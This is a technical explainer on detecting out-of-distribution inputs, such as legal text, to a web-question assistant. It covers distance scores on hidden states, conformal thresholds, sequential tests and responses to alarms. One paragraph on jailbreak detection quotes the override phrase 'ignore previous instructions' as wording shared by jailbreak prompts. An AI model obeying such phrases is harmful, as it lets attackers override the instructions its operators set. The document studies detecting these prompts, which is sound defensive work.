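The attention detector was most confident about reviews full of dots, asterisks and leftover HTML. It was close to chance on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which resemble the reference in sentence structure and length. Pollano and colleagues conclude that the detector responds more to a text's grammar and flow than to its meaning. Length may also contribute, because a longer text produces more points and one of the features is an entropy whose maximum rises with the number of points.

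To test a legal detector for the same weakness, the developer removes citations, section numbers, headings, line breaks and capital letters from the text, then runs the detector again. The developer must clean both groups the same way and put the same prompt template back afterward. Cleaning only the contracts would leave new traces, such as sentences that break off where a citation was removed.

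If the AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.70, the detector may still work for whole documents that users paste in, but the lower figure is a better guide to how well it would work on a clause typed from memory.

The stripped texts may still share one publisher's habits, so the next check uses the legal source the developer kept out of the development set. In the first version of the safety study, a Mahalanobis distance on nine features of the path through the layers scored 0.847 on the main jailbreak dataset and 0.764 on a second one. Both are jailbreak datasets, so the drop gives some idea of how much a result can depend on the source of the texts.

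### When the ranking is backward

Even after these checks, the score can rank texts in the wrong order. On length-matched hate-speech data, a linear classifier that Saghir trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644, so the features contain some information about the class. A distance from the reference, computed on the same features, scored 0.444, so it ranked the hateful tweets as slightly more typical than the ordinary ones.

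The reason lies in what an average distance measures. Let μ be the mean of the reference vectors and m the mean of the OOD vectors z. Each difference from the reference mean splits into two parts:

z − μ = (m − μ) + (z − m)

After squaring, the cross term averages to zero, because z − m has mean zero. This leaves

E‖z − μ‖² = ‖m − μ‖² + E‖z − m‖²

The first term measures how far the OOD group's center is from the reference center, and the second measures the group's spread around its own center. For new texts from the reference source, the first term is zero, so their average score is just their spread. An OOD group therefore gets a lower average score than these texts when its two terms add up to less than their spread.

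For example, on a single coordinate, the reference data might have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, while the OOD group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The mean squared distance from 0 is then 4 for the reference data and 1² + 1 = 2 for the OOD group, so the OOD group looks more typical than the reference data.

If both groups follow normal distributions, ranking by distance gives an AUROC of about 0.41. Ranking by the coordinate itself gives 0.67, because OOD values tend to be higher. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to use that difference, but distance is the same for +1 and −1. The hate-speech results have the same pattern.

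Mahalanobis distance has the same problem, since it only rescales the coordinates first. After rescaling, the reference's average squared distance from its center is one per coordinate, or 2,560 for Qwen3-4B. An OOD group with 80% of the reference's variance in every direction would average 2,048 plus the squared distance between the two centers. The centers would have to be more than 22 standard deviations apart before the OOD group's average squared distance exceeded the reference's. The same geometry can give a narrow source a higher likelihood than the broad one a model was trained on.

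### Could legal boilerplate look typical?

Contracts reuse standard clauses, so their vectors may have much less spread than those of everyday questions. If their center is also fairly close to that of the questions, the derivation suggests that a distance score would rank the contracts as more typical than the questions.

Length could add to the effect. If the vectors of a text's tokens varied independently, the variance of their average would be inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so it would be 40 times smaller for 400 tokens than for 10. Tokens in a real text are related, so the variance would shrink less. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) also argues that length is not the main reason averaged vectors crowd together. It gives more weight to changes of subject within a text, which suggests that the averaged vectors of contract clauses on a single subject would crowd together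 less than the clauses' length implies.

Jailbreak prompts are a partly similar case, since many of them reuse phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". In Saghir's first version, detectors based on seven embedding models scored between 0.10 and 0.48 on these prompts before length matching. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.14. But the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B ranked the same kind of prompts in the right direction, scoring 0.684 after length matching, so repeated wording doesn't always reverse the ranking.

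There are also good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Legal prose may lie so far from everyday questions that this distance outweighs any lack of spread. Contracts may vary in directions where questions hardly vary, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in those directions. In the translation test by Hofmann and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.605 on legal text, which is poor but better than chance.

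No published study seems to have measured both the distance between the centers of web questions and legal text and the spread of the legal passages under the reference's scaling. A developer could compute both from the questions used to fit the detector and a few hundred development passages.

### Where the reversal did not repeat

The hate-speech reversal depends on more than the task. In the first version of the paper, distance on the nine layer features scored 0.605 with Qwen3-0.6B and between 0.545 and 0.595 with four other models. Saghir had chosen those features partly by removing others whenever this improved the distance score's AUROC, which requires OOD labels, so the 0.605 may overstate how well distance works. A reversal did appear on ironic tweets, but the validation stage on Civil Comments was inconclusive.

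In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested many pretrained vision models and found that the reliability of Mahalanobis distance varied widely between them. This suggests that the choice of features matters a great deal, so a developer should repeat the audit after changing the model or the layer.

### Why flipping the sign is not a repair

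Reversing the score turns a test result of 0.444 into 0.556, but choosing the sign after seeing the test labels guarantees a result of at least 0.5, even for a useless score. With 200 texts in each class, the better sign of a useless score gives about 0.52 on average. The best of 20 unrelated useless scores, with signs chosen the same way, would typically reach 0.56.

Reversing the score can also fail when the OOD source changes. A distance score that ranks tightly grouped boilerplate backward may rank medical notes correctly, so reversing it would fix the ranking for the boilerplate but ruin it for the notes. If distance has an AUROC of 0.85 on the medical notes, the reversed score has 0.15. Even a sign chosen on labelled development data therefore needs to be tested on new sources.

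A detector can flag unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones without OOD labels, because it can get the normal range from the reference texts alone. With 2,560 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the squared distances of the reference texts would have a standard deviation of about 72. A group of texts that averaged 2,048 would then be about seven standard deviations below the reference average of 2,560. Real hidden states are less regular, so the gap would probably be smaller. In the one-coordinate example, flagging small distances would hardly help, because many reference texts are also close to the center.

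## Setting a threshold and handling flagged inputs

Once a score has passed these checks, the developer has to choose a threshold above which the system treats an input as OOD. The developer can't choose it from AUROC alone, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare legal inputs are in live traffic.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are legal texts, and a threshold flags 95% of them but also 5% of the ordinary questions. The system then flags 95 legal texts and 495 ordinary questions, so only 16% of the flagged requests are legal texts. This detector would still have an AUROC of 0.99 if both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

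If π is the share of inputs that are legal, R the share of those that the detector catches and α the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)α)

If 10% of the traffic were legal text, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1% were, the developer would have to lower α to just below 1%, while still catching as many legal texts, for half the alarms to be correct. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about phishing. If a security team receives 50,000 emails a day and 1% are phishing, a false-alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to reviewers each day. A rate of 1.5% sends about 750, but the difference would hardly show on a test set with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails.

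### Split conformal calibration

Split conformal calibration controls the false-alarm rate using ordinary questions alone:

1. Freeze everything that affects the score, including the model, its numerical precision, the prompt template and the layer.
2. Score n ID texts that played no part in fitting the detector or choosing the signal.
3. Choose α, the share of ordinary inputs that the system may flag.
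4. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and take the one at position (n + 1)α, rounded down. This is the threshold.
5. Flag any new input that scores above it.

With 999 calibration texts and α = 5%, the threshold is the 50th-highest score. A new ordinary question is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks among the 999 scores, and 50 of those ranks are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores because it depends only on their order. For the 1,500 calibration questions in the worked design, the threshold would be the 75th-highest score.

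The same rule can use a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as x's) / (n + 1)

The system flags x when p(x) is at most α. Because p(x) is a rank among ordinary questions, a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that x has a 3% chance of being ordinary. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration texts is 1/(n + 1), so with 99 texts the system can't flag anything if α is below 1%.

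*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for rejecting requests that a service doesn't support, gives the bound as α + 1/(n + 1). For α = 5% and 999 texts, the bound is 5.1%, slightly looser than the one from the ranking argument.

Either figure is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain that the true rate for one particular set follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(50, 950). That rate has a 95% chance of being between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half of all calibration sets would give a rate above 5%. Setting the threshold at the 41st-highest score instead of the 50th gives the developer about a 91% chance of staying at or below 5%, but catches fewer legal texts. Low targets are harder to meet, and even with 1,600 calibration points, a 1% target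 can easily produce a rate above 1.5%.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, drew 53 calibration sets of 10,000 photographs of house numbers and found that the false-alarm rates closely matched the predicted Beta distribution. They also point out that AUROC and FPR95 vary with the test set in the same way, so a small benchmark can make a detector look better than it is.

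### When ordinary traffic changes

The bound assumes that the calibration texts and future ordinary questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A changing mix of web questions breaks this assumption. Suppose 70% of the calibration questions are short and 30% are long, and the threshold flags 2% of the short ones and 12% of the long ones, or 5% overall. If long questions later make up 60% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 8%, although neither kind of question has changed.

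For such cases, Bista and colleagues give an upper limit of α + d on the false-alarm rate, where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of ordinary inputs. In this example d is 0.30, so the limit is 35%, which is not very useful.

Their measurements show a smaller effect. They calibrated a BERT classifier to flag 1% of legitimate emails from the company Enron, and it flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another collection, SpamAssassin. When they calibrated and tested it on SpamAssassin, it flagged 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1% in both directions.

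Several methods try to restore the bound. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompt, which made their prediction sets' coverage more reliable on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses a changing mix of groups, but its main guarantee depends on a well-calibrated classifier that recognizes the groups. For the web-question assistant, it may be simpler to set separate thresholds for short and long questions and recalibrate monthly.

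*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets and found that changing a model's numerical precision or sampling temperature after calibration could make the results much less reliable than expected from the original test. Temperature affects only scores that use a generated answer.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that outliers in the calibration set, such as stray leases among the questions, tend to make the test too cautious about flagging inputs. If 20 of the 999 calibration texts are leases with the highest scores, the 50th-highest score overall is only the 30th-highest among the questions. The false-alarm rate drops to about 3%, and the system catches fewer legal texts.

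### The bound says nothing about legal texts caught

A detector that scored inputs at random would satisfy the bound by flagging 5% of the questions, but it would catch only 5% of the leases. A detector with a good AUROC can fail in a similar way. If every legal text scored above 84% of the ordinary questions but below the other 16%, the AUROC would be 0.84, but a threshold that flagged 5% of the questions would catch no legal texts.

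Coarse scores cause a related problem. Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how suspicious emails were from 0 to 1, and it used only ten different values. With a target of 1% false alarms, a threshold tuned on validation data caught 88.7% of the phishing and spam but flagged 1.5% of the legitimate emails. Conformal calibration had to move to the next available value, which lowered false alarms to 0.1% and the share caught to 56.4%. A developer who asks a model to rate how much a text resembles legal writing should expect the same difficulty. Averaging several sampled ratings can help. In a separate run with random sampling, the average of three ratings caught 73.2% of the phishing and spam, compared with 28.5% for a single rating.

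### SCOPE's linear classifier

SCOPE puts a calibrated threshold on a classifier that reads hidden states. At every layer, it takes the last token's vector z and trains a linear classifier to separate ID texts from a development set of OOD texts:

S(x) = σ(wᵀz + b)

Here w is a vector of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. SCOPE picks the layer with the highest AUROC on development texts that the classifier didn't train on, then freezes the layer and the classifier. Training uses 70% of the ID texts, calibration 10% and testing 20%. The language model doesn't change, and the classifier adds about 1.5% to the time of a forward pass.

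Li and colleagues compared this classifier with several detectors that use the final layer or the output of Llama 2 7B. The references were SST-2 film-review sentences, 20 Newsgroups, two groups of CLINC150 requests and half the intents in Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank. These are the AUROCs:

| Reference | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Maximum softmax | Energy | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
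| SST-2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.636 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.799 | 0.707 | 0.986 |
| CLINC150 banking | 0.799 | 0.534 | 0.890 | 0.887 | 1.000 |
| CLINC150 travel | 0.861 | 0.636 | 0.912 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Banking77 intents | 0.671 | 0.418 | 0.468 | 0.418 | 0.958 |

Mahalanobis distance is nearly perfect on the far-OOD pair with SST-2 as the reference but drops to 0.671 on the fine-grained banking intents, where the linear classifier reaches 0.958. The comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained on OOD examples, while Mahalanobis distance used only the reference data. SCOPE also used OOD examples to choose the layer. Doing the same for the web-question assistant would require collecting legal texts in advance.

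A second experiment kept the selected layer and changed only the score. The "caught" columns show the share of test inputs that the system flagged at a threshold calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Reference and test inputs | Linear AUROC | Linear, caught | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, translation data | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups, MNLI sentence pairs | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
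| CLINC150 travel, CLINC150 banking | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| Banking77 intents, other Banking77 intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| Banking77 intents, paraphrases of the same intents | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| SST-2, more SST-2 | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

The linear classifier loses its advantage here. On the Banking77 intents it scores 0.45, slightly worse than chance, and the paper doesn't explain the large drop from the earlier 0.958. On the newsgroups, the classifier trained on short questions from the TREC dataset as its OOD examples, and it flagged only 40% of the MNLI pairs. Mahalanobis distance ranked those pairs better but flagged none of them, as in the invented case with an AUROC of 0.84.

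Qwen2.5 14B paraphrased 500 banking questions without changing their intent, and Mahalanobis distance flagged essentially all of them. The same score might produce many false alarms if users of the web-question assistant started polishing their questions with a writing tool.

In a further test across five references, the calibrated classifier's measured false-alarm rate ranged from 1.1% to 8.6%, against a target of 5%. Small calibration sets may explain some of this spread, since only a tenth of the in-distribution data was used for calibration.

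### Evidence from a stream of inputs

SCOPE also tests whether a system is rejecting inputs more often than its calibration allows. The test keeps a running number E, which starts at 1. Given a baseline rejection rate p₀ and a higher alternative rate p₁, it updates E after every input:

- after a rejection, multiply E by p₁ / p₀
- after an acceptance, multiply E by (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

With a baseline rejection rate of 0.05 and an alternative of 0.5, each rejection multiplies the evidence by 10 and each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.53. Two rejections at the start of the stream bring the evidence to 100, which exceeds a limit of 20. A rejection, an acceptance and another rejection bring it to about 53, which also exceeds the limit.

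If the true rejection rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.526 = 1, so E does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check E after every request without raising the risk of a false alarm. Li and colleagues use stricter defaults, with an alternative of 0.30 and a limit of 100, which E reaches after about three rejections in a row.

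Passing the limit is evidence about the stream as a whole and doesn't identify which inputs are legal text, so an operator shouldn't refuse a particular question because the two before it triggered alarms. On the Banking77 intents, Mahalanobis distance detected only 18% of individual OOD inputs, yet the evidence passed the limit in 76% of the OOD streams.

The test can also miss legal texts that arrive among many ordinary questions. With an alternative of 0.5, the evidence tends to grow only if the system rejects more than about 22% of inputs. The detector at the start of this section reaches that rate only when legal texts make up about 19% of the traffic. When they make up 1%, it rejects 5.9% of inputs, and the evidence shrinks.

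An alternative rate of 0.059 would suit this case better, but it would take about 3,700 requests to pass the limit. The baseline would also need to be very accurate, because a threshold set from 999 calibration texts could easily have a true false-alarm rate of 5.9% with no legal traffic.

The test also reacts slowly after a long quiet period. After 100 ordinary requests with five rejections, E is so small that the system would need 23 rejections in a row to pass the limit of 20. Restarting the test every day would solve this, but each restart adds a risk of a false alarm. Li and colleagues also shuffled their test inputs, whereas a real user may paste in ten clauses from the same lease one after another.

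### Dropout tolerance in specialized models

For a model fine-tuned for one field, another signal of an out-of-distribution input is how many of a layer's neurons can be switched off before the model's answer changes. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Polysemantic Dropout*. They expect a specialized model to store familiar knowledge redundantly, so its answers to questions in its own field should stay the same with more neurons switched off.

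The method first generates a normal answer and lists the 30 most active neurons in a layer at the answer's last token. It then switches them off five at a time and generates a new answer after each step. A version of GPT-4o judges whether the meaning has changed. The dropout tolerance is the share of neurons switched off when the meaning changes, and the OOD score is 1 minus the tolerance.

Gupta and colleagues compute a p-value in each of three layers and combine them by doubling their average. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 combine to give 0.04. Doubling the average keeps the false-alarm bound valid even when the layers' results depend on each other.

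The tests used two medical versions of Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye care and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The out-of-distribution questions came from COVID-QA, which covers COVID-19 research, and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions.

| Specialized model | AUROC, COVID-QA | AUROC, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| EYE-LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| MentaLLaMA | 0.95 | 0.96 |

For EYE-LLaMA, the measured false-alarm rate stayed within the limit at every threshold from 0 to 0.5. For MentaLLaMA, the rate exceeded the limit at some of the higher thresholds. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to calibration data that didn't represent the field well enough.

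With EYE-LLaMA and COVID-QA, the raw score from layer 7 had an AUROC of 0.53, while the p-value from the same layer had 0.77. Converting a score to a p-value preserves the ranking apart from ties, so it shouldn't normally produce such a gain. Different treatment of answers that never changed might explain the gain, but the paper doesn't explain it.

A question's format may also affect its score. Multiple-choice questions made up about 41% of the EYE-LLaMA questions whose answers changed most easily, but 10% of those whose answers took more than 30 neurons to change. MedMCQA is entirely multiple choice, so part of its higher AUROC may come from the format.

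The method takes a lot of computation for a live service, because it can require generating and judging up to 18 extra answers for each input. It also allows at most six different scores per layer. If more than 5% of calibration answers change at the first step, no input can get a p-value of 5% or less in that layer. The experiments don't cover law or a general assistant, which has no single specialty whose answers should be unusually robust.

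### Responding to an alarm

The right threshold depends on what the system does with flagged inputs. In the opening example, the detector raises 495 false alarms for every 95 legal texts it catches, so it is worth using if the benefit of catching a legal text is more than about 5.2 times the harm of a false alarm.

| Response | Cost if the input is an ordinary question | What can still go wrong with a legal text |
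|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no answer to a question that the assistant could handle. | The assistant might have answered correctly. |
| Route to a legal model | The answer comes from the wrong specialist. | The model may know the law of another country. |
| Retrieve sources | The answer takes longer and may cite irrelevant passages. | An outdated statute may make a wrong answer look reliable. |
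| Ask a person | The user waits and a reviewer wastes time. | The reviewer may lack the legal knowledge to help. |

Refusal is easy to implement, but it would deny 495 users an ordinary answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a model that flags every unfamiliar legal question may avoid false confidence but fail to be useful. Refusal suits cases where a wrong answer could do serious harm and no better response is available.

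Routing works only if the legal model can handle non-legal questions that the detector sends it by mistake. Gupta and colleagues found that MentaLLaMA linked most of its answers to out-of-domain questions to mental health, while EYE-LLaMA's answers were mostly fabricated. A legal model might likewise answer a question about why a pet rabbit is noisy with advice on nuisance claims. The developer could let the legal model return such questions for rerouting.

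Handling a false alarm with retrieval usually takes the fewest resources, so a low threshold is acceptable there. Human review needs a higher threshold because, at five minutes each, the 590 alarms would take about 49 hours. The system could first ask the user whether the text comes from a contract or a court document, which takes a few seconds and would remove many false alarms.

A system can combine these responses by saving the more burdensome ones for smaller p-values. Bista and colleagues do this for email, with review at 0.10, escalation to a specialist at 0.01 and reversible blocking at 0.005. For the assistant, the developer might retrieve sources at 0.05, use the legal model at 0.01 and ask a person at 0.005. On average, at most about 495 of 9,900 ordinary questions would trigger any response, 99 would go to the legal model or a person, and 50 would go to a person. But p-values don't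 measure risk, so a harmless poem might be sent to a person before a risky lease clause is.

If reviewers check a day's inputs as a batch, the developer can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are wrong. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this as a natural measure of error when a system tests many inputs. For a chosen limit q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q on average, even though all the p-values share one calibration set.

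Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 999 calibration questions, q is 20%, and 95 legal texts score above every calibration question. The procedure would flag about 115 inputs, about 20 of them ordinary. With a weaker detector, it might flag almost nothing.

Recalibrating only on questions that passed the detector raises the false-alarm rate. The 5% with the highest scores are missing from that sample, so the new threshold flags another 5% of the rest. On the original traffic, the rate rises from 5% to 9.75% after one round and about 14% after two. The developer can avoid this by drawing a random sample from all incoming requests, including flagged ones, and having a person remove the legal texts before recalibrating.
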